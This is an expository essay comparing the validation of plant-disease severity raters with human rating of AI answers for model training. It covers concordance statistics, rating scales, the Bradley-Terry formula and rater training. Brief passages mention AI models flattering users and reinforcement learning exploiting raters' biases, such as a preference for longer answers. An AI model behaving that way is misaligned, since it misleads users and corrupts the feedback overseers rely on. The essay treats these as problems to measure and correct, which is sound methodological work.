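The groups overlapped, though. One novice averaged exactly 3.6 percent on the lightly diseased fruit of the first set, and Bock and colleagues note that some novices were both accurate and precise while some experienced raters were not. Fifteen years in the field is a reasonable basis for inviting someone to rate, but it can't replace testing them. The groups are small, and the heavily diseased range contains only eight images per set, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

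Experienced raters' concordance on lightly diseased fruit was 0.28 in both sets, so concordance alone would not show that their errors had changed. In the first set, their precision was fairly good (an average r of 0.71) but their bias was severe (Cb of 0.39). In the second, their bias was milder (Cb of 0.56) but their precision was worse (an average r of 0.52).

### Why raters look worse when items are similar

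The experienced raters' concordance was lowest on lightly diseased fruit, yet their errors in percentage points were smallest there. The curve that Bock and colleagues fitted to the errors gives a typical miss of about 3.6 points at 4 percent severity and about 10 points at 50 percent. The fit is loose, but the errors clearly grow between those two severities. Why is concordance so much better where the errors are nearly three times as large?

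Some rearrangement of Lin's formula gives the answer:

ρc = 1 − (mean squared error) / (Sx² + Sy² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

The coefficient compares the errors with the spread of the values. If the items hardly differ, the denominator is small, and even modest errors amount to most of it.

Suppose a rater has no bias at all and makes random errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, about the size of soybean rater 3's errors. First the rater judges leaves that range from nearly healthy to nearly dead, with a standard deviation of 25. The variance of the actual values is 625, the variance of the estimates is 625 + 36, and the covariance is 625, so

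ρc = 2 × 625 / (625 + 661) = 0.97

Then the same rater, making errors of the same size, judges leaves that are all about equally sick, with a standard deviation of 3:

ρc = 2 × 9 / (9 + 45) = 0.33

By the labels in use, the rater has gone from excellent to useless without changing in any way. The other statistics move as well:

| Spread of the items (standard deviation) | r | Cb | ρc | ICC between two such raters |
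|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Even Cb falls, although this rater is unbiased, because scatter makes the estimates vary more than the leaves' actual severities. The narrow range of severities probably explains much of the pecan result. The actual severities of the lightly diseased fruit in the second set had a standard deviation of only 1.3. An unbiased rater with a scatter of 3 points would score 0.27 on such fruit, close to what the experts scored. But the experts also overestimated, so the narrow range doesn't explain the whole result.

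El Jarroudi and colleagues compared four raters' estimates of Septoria leaf blotch, a disease of wheat, with image analysis on leaves from 0 to 100 percent diseased. Over the full range, every rater had a concordance coefficient between 0.92 and 0.99. When the researchers divided the same data into bands ten percentage points wide, the coefficients within the bands ranged from −0.12 to 0.99. Some raters could tell a sick leaf from a healthy one almost perfectly but, in some band, could not put the leaves in order of severity. Dividing the data also showed differences between the raters that the overall figures had hidden.

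Bock and colleagues conclude from the pecan results that researchers should test raters over the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. This is sound advice for comparing studies, but a test of whether a rater is good enough should use the range the rater will face. A breeder choosing among twenty resistant varieties, all with less than 10 percent disease, gains little from a rater who scored 0.97 on leaves across the whole range.

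Human feedback for AI tends to resemble the breeder's problem. Developers often ask people to compare several answers that one capable model gave to the same prompt, and these may differ very little. By the arithmetic above, agreement should then be low even among careful raters. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same result for choices between two answers. If the better answer leads by two points, each rater picks it 88% of the time, and two independent raters agree on 79% of pairs. If it leads by half a point, each rater picks it 62% of the time, and they agree on only 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

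So a low ICC or agreement rate for AI answers has at least two possible explanations, poor raters or similar answers. Similar answers could partly explain the psychiatrists' low ICCs in the mental health study, but they are very unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the psychiatrists gave conflicting reasons for their ratings. Publishing the spread of the ratings and the size of the disagreements in scale points beside the coefficient would be easy and would help to distinguish the two explanations.

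A developer can also raise any of these coefficients by adding some terrible answers to the test, because every rater will mark them down. This does not improve the raters' judgement of good answers. As a model improves, its worst answers disappear and the remaining ones become more similar in quality, so an agreement rate measured on an early version may overstate agreement on a later one.

### Where raters scatter most

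The scatter in raters' estimates, measured in percentage points, changes with disease severity in a pattern that Kranz first described in 1970. His 200 raters' estimates varied little for nearly healthy leaves, more as severity rose towards 50 percent, and less again as it approached 100. According to the 2021 review by Bock and colleagues, the standard deviation was usually greatest between about 18 and 62 percent. Later studies found much the same pattern when 28 raters assessed 200 leaves with citrus canker and when 37 raters assessed 50 leaves with soybean rust.

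The limits of the scale probably explain part of the pattern. Nobody can underestimate a leaf that is 2 percent diseased by more than two points, or overestimate one that is 98 percent diseased by more than two, while a half-diseased leaf leaves room for large mistakes in both directions. Whatever the cause, a single figure for a rater's error will be wrong for most leaves, too large near the ends of the scale and too small near the middle.

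Scores from 1 to 5 for AI answers also have ends, so they may show a similar pattern, though the leaf data cannot confirm it. If they do, raters agree closely on answers that average 1.2 or 4.8 partly because the scale leaves little room to differ. A developer who keeps only the items on which raters agree would then discard mainly the middling answers.

### Errors that raters share

Averaging over more raters reduces scatter but doesn't remove a bias they share. Parker, Shaw and Royle (1995), in *The reliability of visual estimates of disease severity on cereal leaves*, compared estimates of wheat disease with image analysis and found that even the averaged estimates differed substantially from the actual severities. Errors of this sort changed the conclusions of an experiment on three seed treatments against mildew in barley.

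The pecan data show the same thing. For lightly diseased fruit, the five experienced raters' estimates average 8.1 percent in the first set, more than twice the actual 3.6 percent, and 5.7 percent in the second, where the actual figure is 3.8. Their joint error is proportionally smaller for heavily diseased fruit, with averages of 50.9 percent against an actual 46.5 in the first set and 53.4 against 49.3 in the second. The soybean raters jointly underestimated disease. Averaging their four estimates for each leaf gives a concordance of 0.70, lower than rater 3's alone.

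Overestimating light disease is the best documented of these shared errors. Sherwood, Berg and colleagues (1983), in *Illusions in Visual Assessment of Stagonospora Leaf Spot of Orchardgrass*, asked ten experienced scorers to estimate the spotted area of grass leaves by matching them against published diagrams. The researchers measured the actual area by weighing paper replicas of photographs. Nine of the ten scorers usually overestimated it. The error was worst on the least diseased leaves, where estimates were often two to three times the actual area.

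Sherwood and colleagues also found that when two leaves had the same total spotted area, scorers usually gave the higher score to the leaf with more but smaller spots. For five of the ten scorers, the overestimate grew in proportion to the number of spots. These scorers seem to have responded partly to the number of spots, although they were asked how much of the leaf the spots covered. *From visual estimates to fully automated sensor-based measurements of plant disease severity* cites two later studies with the same finding.

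This kind of error distorts comparisons as well as single values. If a disease spreads from 2 to 20 percent of a leaf but a rater estimates 5 and 24 percent, a tenfold increase looks less than fivefold. Sherwood and colleagues warned that equations for epidemic growth would underestimate the true rate for this reason. Similarly, a developer whose raters score poor answers too generously would underestimate how much a new model had improved on an old one.

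Raters also share a habit of favouring multiples of five and ten in estimates above 10 or 20 percent. The four soybean raters gave 46 estimates of 10 percent or more, and 20 of these were multiples of five, about twice as many as expected by chance. This does little harm when leaves differ widely, but if two treatments differ by three points, raters may well put both at 15 percent.

Shared errors also inflate the ICC, because the formula's variance between items includes everything the raters agree about, even their mistakes. Suppose that real differences between leaves contribute a variance of 9, that the number of spots misleads all raters in the same way, adding another 9, and that private errors add 4. The ICC is then 18 / 22, or 0.82, which most people would call good, but only 9 / 22 of the variance, or 0.41, comes from the disease. If the raters learned to ignore the number of spots,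 their ratings would be more accurate, but the ICC would drop to 9 / 13, or 0.69.

### Shared errors in ratings of AI answers

An obvious feature of an AI answer, such as its length, can influence people's judgement of something else about it, much as spots influenced the grass scorers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025), people read a language model's explanation and estimated how likely its answer was to be correct. The questions had known answers, which served as the equivalent of an actual value. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the added length did not make the answers more accurate. Wording that expressed certainty had a similar effect.

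Flattery is harder to study in this way because there is often no correct answer to compare with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with AI models. They rated responses that took their side as higher in quality, although such responses left them less willing to repair the conflict. The ratings may have been right if "quality" meant being pleasant to read, but they look doubtful if it meant being good for the person who asked.

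Both studies tested members of the public, and expert raters may be less susceptible. The grass scorers were misled despite their experience, which is a reason to check experts but doesn't prove that they will make the same mistake.

The comparison with plants holds only partly. The grass scorers' general overestimate mattered because researchers used the percentages themselves, and it would have disappeared if the scorers had only chosen between two items. The error from counting spots is closer to a preference for length, since both remain when raters choose between two items. Raters may also make the same error because they lack the same information, as happened with the two researchers who rated films of care robots.

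Sherwood and colleagues' comparison of leaves with equal spotted areas suggests a test that any developer could run. The developer would write a longer version of each of a hundred answers, adding words but no information, and ask raters which version is better. Raters who ignore length would choose the longer version about half the time, and raters who dislike padding would choose it less often. If they chose it 65 times, chance alone would produce a result that far above 50 only about twice in a thousand tries. The developer could also test for flattery by adding a compliment to one version, and for confidence by removing the hedges, provided the answer deserves that confidence.

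The Bradley-Terry formula converts the result to an error on the reward model's scale. A 65% preference corresponds to ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62 points in favour of the longer answer. If that preference carries over to ordinary comparisons, a shorter answer must be 0.62 points better for raters to choose it half the time. This resembles the figure a plant pathologist would report for a biased rater, and the developer can calculate it without knowing any answer's true quality. However, the method covers only the features that someone thought to test, and reinforcement learning can also exploit the others.

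## Choosing the rating scale

A rater can write that a leaf is 37 percent diseased, tick a box marked 25 to 50 percent, or say only that it looks worse than the leaf beside it. Turning these answers into numbers requires a rule, and every such rule contains an assumption about how people judge. Plant pathologists used their best-known scale for 37 years before anyone seriously questioned the law of perception behind it, which turned out to be wrong.

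### The Horsfall-Barratt scale

James Horsfall and R. W. Barratt proposed their 12 classes in a short abstract in 1945. The classes are narrow at both ends and wide in the middle (a leaf exactly on a boundary belongs to the lower class):

| Class | Severity (%) | Class | Severity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 100 |
| 2 | above 0 to 3 | 11 | 97 to just under 100 |
| 3 | 3 to 6 | 10 | 94 to 97 |
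| 4 | 6 to 12 | 9 | 87 to 94 |
| 5 | 12 to 25 | 8 | 75 to 87 |
| 6 | 25 to 50 | 7 | 50 to 75 |

Horsfall (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled the two principles behind this design. The first is that the eye "reads in logarithms", so the class limits roughly double from 3 to 50 percent. The second is that the eye sees diseased tissue below 50 percent but healthy tissue above, so the upper half of the scale mirrors the lower.

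The logarithms came from the Weber-Fechner law, which combines two separate claims from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. Weber's law holds that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the starting amount, so a rater who can just tell 10 percent from 11 can just tell 40 from 44. Fechner added that all such steps feel equally large. If he was right, a change from 25 to 50 percent looks the same size as a change from 3 to 6, and dividing the middle of the scale more finely would be of little use.

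The 2021 review by Bock and colleagues calls this law perhaps the dominant idea in the field for many decades. Designers of reference diagrams also used it to space their pictures. Hebert raised the first strong objection in a 1982 letter to a journal, *The Rationale for the Horsfall-Barratt Plant Disease Assessment Scale*. In *Standardization of Disease Assessment and Product Performance Reporting* (1990), plant pathologists in industry refused to endorse the scale because nobody had confirmed the law under practical rating conditions. They also objected that the scale makes effective treatments harder to identify, because some of the most important results in a product trial lie between 0 and 15 percent. This objection is less convincing, since the scale's classes are narrowest near zero.

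Forbes and Korva (1994), in *The effect of using a Horsfall-Barratt scale on precision and accuracy*, had 11 people estimate late blight of potato as a percentage and another 10 use a scale of the Horsfall-Barratt type. The raters' percentages differed most in the middle of the range, as Horsfall and Barratt had predicted. Converting the percentages to classes afterwards evened out this variation, but having raters use the classes in the field did not, perhaps because they unconsciously treated the unequal classes as equal steps. The percentages were also more precise and accurate, though part of the gap may be due to different people using the two methods. In a later experiment on strawberry leaves, cited in Bock and colleagues' review, the scale was again neither more accurate nor more reliable than percentages.

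Nutter and Esker (2006), in *The role of psychophysics in phytopathology*, tested the Weber-Fechner law. Raters could accurately distinguish severities between 25 and 50 percent for leaf rust on wheat and downy mildew on grapevines, which Horsfall and Barratt had claimed they could not do. The raters' estimates also rose linearly with actual severity, rather than logarithmically as Horsfall and Barratt had proposed. Weber's law appeared to hold, so raters do need a bigger gap to notice a difference between two diseased leaves than between two nearly healthy ones. Fechner's law, which treats equally noticeable steps as equal amounts of perceived disease, did not appear to hold.

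In *The Nuances of Plant Disease Severity Estimation Using Quantitative Ordinal Scales*, Bock, Del Ponte and Chiang (2024) consider the logarithmic assumptions debunked, but note that people still use the scale and others like it.

### What wide classes cost

A scale with a false justification might still work well enough. In *Some Consequences of Using the Horsfall-Barratt Scale for Hypothesis Testing*, Bock, Gottwald and colleagues (2010) simulated experiments to estimate how often those using the scale would miss a real difference between two treatments.

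They first built a model of a typical rater from three people who had each assessed 200 grapefruit leaves with citrus canker twice. The raters' average estimate matched the actual severity, and their scatter followed a curve:

standard deviation = 19.08 × severity / (29.65 + severity)

This gives a scatter of 4.8 points for a leaf with 10 percent disease and 11 points for one with 40 percent. Individual estimates followed a lognormal distribution, which never falls below zero and has a long tail of overestimates.

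In the main comparison, the researchers drew leaves from two imaginary populations whose average severities differed by ten percentage points and simulated a severity estimate for each leaf. They ran a t test on the estimated percentages, then replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its class and ran the test again. They repeated this 10,000 times and counted how often each test detected the difference. The test on percentages detected it more often, and in the worst cases the scale needed 50% more leaves to match it. The scale's disadvantage was small when average severity was below 20 percent or when each sample contained at least 50 leaves. When the populations did not differ, both methods gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as they should.

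Accurate raters lost the most. A rough calculation shows why. Replacing every estimate in a 25-point class with the midpoint adds a variance of about 25² / 12, or 52, whoever the rater is. The number of leaves needed grows in proportion to the total variance, which also includes the rater's scatter and the real variation between leaves (25 in the simulation). At 40 percent severity:

| Rater's scatter (points) | Variance with percentages | Variance with the scale | Extra leaves needed |
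|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 55 | 107 | 95% |
| 11 | 145 | 197 | 36% |
| 22 | 505 | 557 | 10% |

This shortcut is crude for such wide classes, but it matches the pattern in the simulation. Very accurate raters almost always detected the difference when they used percentages, and did so somewhat less often with the scale. Very inaccurate raters did about equally badly with either method.

The simulation was also a best case for the scale, since it placed every estimate in the class where it belonged and gave the raters no bias. In the 2015 study by Bock and colleagues, converting real estimates of wheat disease to class midpoints lowered the concordance coefficient for most raters on most dates, by 0.003 to 0.468.

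### How often experts choose the wrong class

In the 2013 study by Bock and colleagues, the pecan raters also assigned the classes directly. The published counts add up to 204 wrong classes in 380 ratings (54%) for the experienced raters and 236 in 380 (62%) for the novices. For heavily diseased fruit, the correct class was always either 25 to 50% or 50 to 75%, and the experienced raters still chose the wrong class in 39 of 80 ratings.

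Some of these were near misses. A rater who estimates 26 percent when the actual value is 24 is off by only 2 points but chooses the wrong class. The scale then enlarges the error, because the midpoints of the two classes are 18.5 and 37.5 percent.

On the heavily diseased fruit of the second image set, the experienced raters had a concordance of 0.78 with percentages and 0.50 with classes. On the first set, the figures were closer (0.70 and 0.64), and the difference could have been due to chance. The classes helped in a few places, for instance by reducing the experienced raters' overestimates of lightly diseased fruit in the first set. The experienced raters gave their percentages up to a year before they used the classes, so these comparisons mix the effect of the scale with the effect of time.

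### Why class numbers make bad averages

People who have a column of class numbers tend to average it. Horsfall and Barratt themselves recommended doing so and then reading the severity off a calibration curve, a procedure that later proved to be biased. Two small fields with two leaves each show what can happen:

| | Leaves | Actual average | Average class | Average of class midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
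| Field A | 15% and 15% | 15% | 5 | 18.5% |
| Field B | 1% and 60% | 30.5% | 4.5 | 32% |

Field B has twice as much disease but a lower average class, because averaging class numbers treats all steps as equal. Going from class 2 to class 7 covers far more leaf area than five steps at the bottom of the scale. Averaging the class midpoints instead ranks the two fields correctly here.

Chiang and Bock (2021), in *Understanding the ramifications of quantitative ordinal scales on accuracy of estimates*, recommend midpoints for this reason. They also discuss the disease severity index, a common summary that adds up the class numbers and divides by the highest possible total. If the classes run from 0 to 11 and 5 percent severity falls in class 2, a field where every leaf is 5 percent diseased scores 2/11, or 18 percent, more than three times the actual severity. The index works better for comparing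 treatments. In simulations that Chiang and Bock report, class numbers and midpoints were about equally good for detecting differences, and detection depended instead on how wide the classes were.

The class numbers can also be ambiguous. Horsfall and Barratt numbered their classes from 1 to 12, but Horsfall later used 0 to 11, so "class 4" may mean 6 to 12 percent or 12 to 25 percent.

A proportional odds model needs only the order of the classes, so the analyst doesn't have to assign an amount to each one. The model estimates how much a treatment changes the odds that a leaf falls into a higher class. Chiang and Bock report that it outperformed class midpoints at severities up to 10 percent, was never worse below 40 percent, and was equivalent above that.

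### A scale with sixteen classes

If raters can see differences in the middle of the range, the classes there should be narrower. *What Interval Characteristics Make a Good Categorical Disease Assessment Scale?* (Chiang, Liu and colleagues, 2014) compared percentages with the Horsfall-Barratt scale and four scales in steps of 5 or 10 percentage points, two of which had extra classes for light disease. The Horsfall-Barratt scale was the worst at 20 to 50 percent severity. The scale with 10-point steps and no extra classes was the worst at 5 percent or below, because it puts a leaf with 1 percent disease in the same class as one with 9 percent. Both scales with the extra classes performed as well as percentages.

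The ten-point version has 16 classes. One is for healthy leaves, and the others have upper limits of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent, then 20, 30 and so on up to 100. By the same rough calculation, a ten-point class adds a variance of about 8, compared with 52 for a 25-point class. With ten-point classes, the typical rater in the simulation needs about 6% more leaves.

Raters tend to use round numbers, which is a small problem for this scale because its class boundaries are multiples of ten. A rater who writes "20" probably means roughly 20, but that value falls at the top of the class from 10 to 20, so converting it to the class midpoint changes it to 15. Setting boundaries at 15, 25 and 35 would avoid this. An app for rating leaf spot on table beet avoids it by having the rater pick a class and then a percentage within it. Chiang and Bock report that this worked better with evenly spaced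 classes than with Horsfall-Barratt classes.

Classes remain the right choice when a disease has no measurable area, as with cassava mosaic. They are also reasonable when a breeder needs to sort hundreds of plants roughly, when the plants differ so much that rounding hardly matters, or when raters can't make finer distinctions. Speed is a weaker reason to use them, because one study found that classes saved time but another found no saving, and any time saved may go to rating the extra leaves.

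### Five-point ratings and rubrics for AI answers

A five-point rating of an AI answer resembles a scale of this kind, but its points don't represent percentage ranges and so have no midpoints. Averaging the ratings, like averaging class numbers, assumes that all the steps are equal. Suppose model A gets a 3 for every answer, while model B gets a 1 for half its answers and a 4 for the rest. Model A has the higher average rating, 3 to 2.5. But if the five points are worth 0, 1, 2, 6 and 10 to the user, model B has the higher average value, 3 to 2.

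Sometimes the spacing between rating points doesn't affect which AI model has the higher average. If one model has at least as large a share of answers as the other rated 2 or higher, 3 or higher, 4 or higher, and 5, its average is at least as high under any spacing that keeps the points in order. A developer can check this quickly. If the condition doesn't hold, the proportional odds model is an option, though it also assumes that the difference between the AI models has a particular form.

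Whether a finer scale helps depends on the raters, as it did with leaves. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course rate pairs of AI answers from a public data set. Two people rated each answer from 1 to 5. Their ratings were identical for 36% of answers, one point apart for another 36%, two apart for 18%, and three or four apart for the remaining 10%. These differences imply that each rater's scores scattered by about one point, a variance of about 1. Rounding to whole points contributes only about 1/12 to that variance, so a 100-point scale would have helped these raters very little. A panel of specialists who agree closely might gain more.

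A yes-or-no rubric criterion is a scale with two classes, and the position of the boundary matters a good deal. If every answer passes, the criterion doesn't distinguish between them, much as the class from 0 to 10 percent doesn't distinguish between lightly diseased leaves. Step-DeepResearch went from three classes to two by counting partial success as failure. By the logic of the simulation, this does little harm if graders can't reliably recognise partial success, which seemed to be the case there, and more if they can.

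Adding up the criteria brings back the problem of unequal steps. Giving "exactly five artefacts" a weight of 3 and "well organised" a weight of 1 assumes that the first is worth three times as much as the second. Other sensible weights might reverse the order of two answers, so before training a model on the rewards, it is worth recomputing them with a few alternative weights.

### The Bradley-Terry formula as a law of judgement

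Choosing between two answers does away with classes, but developers still need to convert the choices into scores. The Bradley-Terry formula does this, and solving it for the gap between two answers' scores gives

a − b = ln(P / (1 − P))

where a and b are the scores and P is the share of raters who choose A. The formula assumes that each answer has a single score, that only the difference between scores matters, and that choices follow this particular curve. It has something in common with Fechner's law, since it counts two differences as equally large when people notice them equally often.

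If Weber's law holds, raters asked which of two leaves is sicker can tell 2 percent severity from 4 percent about as reliably as 20 percent from 40 percent. The Bradley-Terry formula would then put the same distance between the leaves in each pair, so the scores would follow the logarithm of severity. They would rank the leaves correctly, but anyone who read them as amounts of disease would repeat Horsfall and Barratt's mistake. Measuring the diseased leaf area would reveal the error, but AI answers have no such quantity to compare the scores with.

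Developers can still test whether the formula fits their raters' choices. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is one point, so A should lead C by two points and win 88% of the time. If A wins only 75% of the time, with 200 independent choices per pair, chance would rarely produce so large a shortfall, and the developer could conclude that the formula is wrong for these answers. Most raters may also prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is kinder, in which case no set of single scores can reproduce all three majorities.

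Careless raters are enough to make the fitted scores shrink large leads proportionally more than small ones. Suppose that 20% of choices are random clicks and the rest follow the formula exactly. An answer with a real lead of one point wins 68% of the time, and the formula gives it a lead of 0.78. An answer with a real lead of four points wins 89% of the time, and the formula gives it a lead of only 2.05. A fourfold difference between the real leads becomes less than a threefold difference in the fitted scores.

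How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the scores. Picking the best of several answers requires only that the scores rank them correctly, which they still do in the example. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, for instance when training balances the reward against a penalty for changing the model too much. Compressed scores would then make large improvements look less worthwhile than they are.

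### Which errors a choice removes

A choice cancels a rater's constant bias but not a preference for long answers, and a little algebra extends this to other errors. Suppose that a rater's impression of an answer is

impression = quality + c + k × length + random error

where c is the rater's constant generosity and k is a liking for long answers. When the rater compares A with B, the difference between the two impressions is

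(quality of A − quality of B) + k × (length of A − length of B) + difference in random errors

If the rater sees both answers together, the constant c cancels out, even if the rater is stricter on some days than on others. A bias that shrinks every value in the same proportion, like soybean rater 1's, doesn't change the order either. The term with k remains, as would any bias tied to a feature that one answer has more of.

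Showing two answers together can bias raters towards whichever comes first. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, with no preference in the other 20%. The researchers attribute the gap to quality, because the first answers had also received somewhat higher ratings when rated individually. Other developers may not have individual ratings to check against, so they should randomise the order.

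Choices between two items also don't record how good or bad either one is. Knowing that one leaf is sicker than another doesn't tell a grower whether severity has passed the level that calls for spraying, and knowing that a medical answer beat a worse one doesn't tell a developer whether it is safe to release. These decisions need absolute ratings, even though such ratings bring back the constant bias that choices remove.

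### When ratings and choices conflict

Developers often assume that choosing between two answers is more reliable than rating each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev could test this because the same people did both tasks on the same 720 pairs of answers, at different times and with the items reshuffled. In the rating task, participants scored each answer separately. In the choice task, they picked the better answer, or neither, and said how much better it was.

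Choices were hardly more reliable than ratings. Two raters made the same choice for 59% of pairs, and the preferences inferred from their separate ratings matched for 54%. After correction for chance, agreement was almost equal (a kappa of 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for ratings). A rater's choice matched the preference implied by their own ratings for only 60% of pairs, about as often as two raters' choices matched.

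Most of these conflicts were mild. In about 28% of pairs, the rater had a preference in one format and none in the other. This is bound to happen on a five-point scale, since two answers can both deserve a 4 while one is slightly better. In another 12%, the rater preferred opposite answers. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement among raters in one format also did so in the other. Discarding "ambiguous" items after a single round of choices may therefore remove many that the same raters would have had no trouble rating.

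Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that ratings and choices may measure different things, but their raters did each task only once, so ordinary inconsistency could also explain the result. A developer could tell these explanations apart by having raters repeat a sample of items in each format after a few weeks. If repeated choices match each other 85% of the time but match the ratings only 60%, the format is changing the judgement. If repeated choices also match each other only 60% of the time, the raters are inconsistent and a new format is unlikely to help much.

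Neither result would show which format is more accurate. Plant pathologists settled that question by comparing both kinds of estimate with measured severity. For AI answers, a developer can approximate this test by planting a factual error in one of two otherwise identical answers and counting how often raters using each format judge the flawed version worse.

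## Instructing and training raters and giving them reference examples

A developer who has settled on a rating format still needs people who can use it well. Plant pathologists have tried four ways to get better estimates: choosing experienced raters, explaining the disease and the task, having raters practise with feedback, and supplying standard area diagrams, which are pictures of specimens with known severity that raters consult while rating. Each has improved estimates in some studies, but they correct different errors, and one widely used set of diagrams made some good raters' estimates worse.

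### Experience

In *Comparison of Assessment of Citrus Canker Foliar Symptoms*, Bock, Parker and colleagues (2009) had five plant pathologists and 23 people who had never assessed disease rate the same 200 leaf images. The two groups were about equally precise at counting lesions, but the pathologists were more precise at estimating area. Actual values accounted for 61% of the variation in the pathologists' estimates of dead tissue, compared with 45% for the novices. When the raters included yellowed tissue, the figures were 73% and 58%. Experience seems to have helped with estimating area, which is hard to do by eye.

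Experience improves a group's accuracy but doesn't guarantee that any one rater will be accurate. Bock and colleagues drew this conclusion from several studies in their 2021 review, and it also held for the pecan raters.

Reference diagrams can make up for a lack of experience. Yadav, de Vos and colleagues (2013), in *Development and validation of standard area diagrams to aid assessment*, had 23 raters assess 40 images of pecan scab twice, first without diagrams and then with them. Experienced raters were significantly more accurate and precise than inexperienced raters only without the diagrams, though they were still faster with them.

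González Domínguez, Martins and colleagues (2014) had ten experienced and ten inexperienced raters assess scab on loquat fruit in 50 images, once without diagrams and twice with them. The diagrams raised the novices' concordance coefficient from 0.82 to 0.95 but did not significantly improve the experienced raters' estimates, and the novices overtook the experienced raters in both accuracy and precision. Perhaps the experienced raters relied on their own habits and paid less attention to the diagrams. Raters in the field seldom learn the actual severity, so years of field work could make their estimates consistent without correcting them.

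### Instruction

Bardsley and Ngugi (2013), in *Reliability and accuracy of visual methods to quantify severity*, had three groups of raters with different levels of experience estimate bacterial spot on three sets of peach or nectarine leaves. Each set had at least 103 leaves, with severities from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers examined the effects of computer training and of instruction from a person. Instruction about the symptoms improved the inexperienced raters' estimates the most. Bardsley and Ngugi conclude that people with very different amounts of experience can rate this disease accurately if they receive enough instruction.

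They also found that experience and natural ability affected accuracy more than reliability. A supervisor who checked only how well the raters agreed would therefore have underestimated how much they differed in skill.

Instruction probably works so well because it makes clear what to measure. In the citrus canker study, concordance ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 for dead and yellowed tissue together, but from 0.19 to 0.84 for dead tissue alone. Raters greatly overestimated the dead tissue. Someone who includes part of the yellow edge will do this even if they judge area well, and a one-sentence explanation could prevent the mistake.

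Bock and colleagues recommend teaching raters where to draw the boundary of a lesion, how symptoms change as the disease develops, which other disorders look similar, and how to use the scale. They also recommend warning raters about common errors, such as overestimating light disease. The advice is sensible, but few experiments support it. In the same review, they list which parts of the instruction matter most as an open question and call for studies like Bardsley and Ngugi's on other diseases.

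### Practice with feedback

Programs that train people to estimate disease severity have existed since 1985. R4PDE's *Training sessions*, a chapter of an online textbook on plant disease, describes a recent one called TraineR. The user chooses the shape, colour, number and size of the lesions, and the program draws them on an oval leaf. The user then estimates the severity as a percentage, and the program displays the estimate beside the actual value. After the last attempt, the program calculates the user's concordance coefficient and plots the errors. The drawings are crude, since lesions can't overlap and severity stops at about 60 percent. Open Plant Pathology's *TraineR2* (2023) describes a later version that uses photographs of real diseases, including citrus canker and soybean rust.

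The 2021 review cites Nutter and Schultz (1995) and three other studies as evidence that computer training improves accuracy. One of those three, a 1995 conference paper by Parker, Shaw and Royle, also suggests that the benefit may not last, so raters may need regular retraining, though nobody seems to have established how often. In a separate 1995 paper, Parker and colleagues found that observers' estimates varied considerably even over short periods, so a single test may not represent a rater's usual work.

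Fast raters may also be less precise. AHDB's *Sampling and monitoring disease in winter wheat*, the summary of a three-year British project, reports that precision and consistency on model leaves may have fallen as raters worked faster. It suggests that assessing disease on a large scale could make observers less proficient. Slowing everyone down will help if hurrying causes the errors, but it may not if careless people simply work faster.

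### What standard area diagrams correct

A rater using standard area diagrams finds the two pictures that the specimen falls between and estimates a percentage from them. Del Ponte, Pethybridge and colleagues (2017), in *Standard Area Diagrams for Aiding Severity Estimation*, reviewed 105 studies published since 1991 that presented 127 sets of diagrams. Most of the studies found that the diagrams improved accuracy.

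Schwanck and Del Ponte (2014), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Severity Estimates*, tested four sets for brown spot of rice, each with a different group of ten novices. Hilton, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Area Diagrams for Pecan Leaf Scab*, tested one set with 36 raters and 80 leaflets. Franceschi, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *A new standard area diagram set for assessment of severity*, tested a new set for soybean rust. These are the average concordance coefficients, along with those from the pecan fruit and loquat studies:

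| Study | Disease | Raters | Without diagrams | With diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwanck and Del Ponte | Rice brown spot | 40 novices | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Hilton and colleagues | Pecan scab on leaves | 36, mixed | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Pecan scab on fruit | 23, mixed | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| González Domínguez and colleagues | Loquat scab | 10 novices | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Franceschi and colleagues | Soybean rust, new set | 18 novices | 0.82 | 0.96 |

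In the rice study, almost all of the gain in concordance came from reduced bias. The bias correction factor, Cb, rose from 0.60 to 0.95, while precision, calculated by dividing concordance by Cb, rose only from roughly 0.88 to 0.92. The novices could already tell fairly well which of two leaves was more diseased, and the diagrams mainly helped them put more accurate numbers on the severity. For pecan fruit, the same calculation gives a precision of 0.92 in both rounds.

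The pecan raters' agreement improved more than their accuracy, with their ICC rising from 0.77 to 0.96. If each rater's estimates correlate at 0.92 with the actual values and the raters' errors are unrelated, two raters should correlate with each other at about 0.92², or 0.85. An ICC of 0.96 suggests that the raters shared most of their remaining error. This is a rough calculation from averages, but the result is plausible because people who look at the same pictures may well misread them in the same way.

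Diagrams can also bias raters toward the severities they show. Schwanck and Del Ponte's raters favoured those exact values, as well as the usual round numbers. According to the 2021 review, raters in some studies treated the severities shown as the only possible answers, although they were supposed to estimate values in between.

### An old set of diagrams and a new one

Researchers in Brazil had used one set of diagrams for soybean rust since the mid-2000s, mainly to compare fungicides. The set had six grey drawings, with severities spaced logarithmically, following the law of perception behind the Horsfall-Barratt scale. Franceschi and colleagues replaced it with ten colour photographs showing severities about 15 percentage points apart, with extra photographs below 10 percent.

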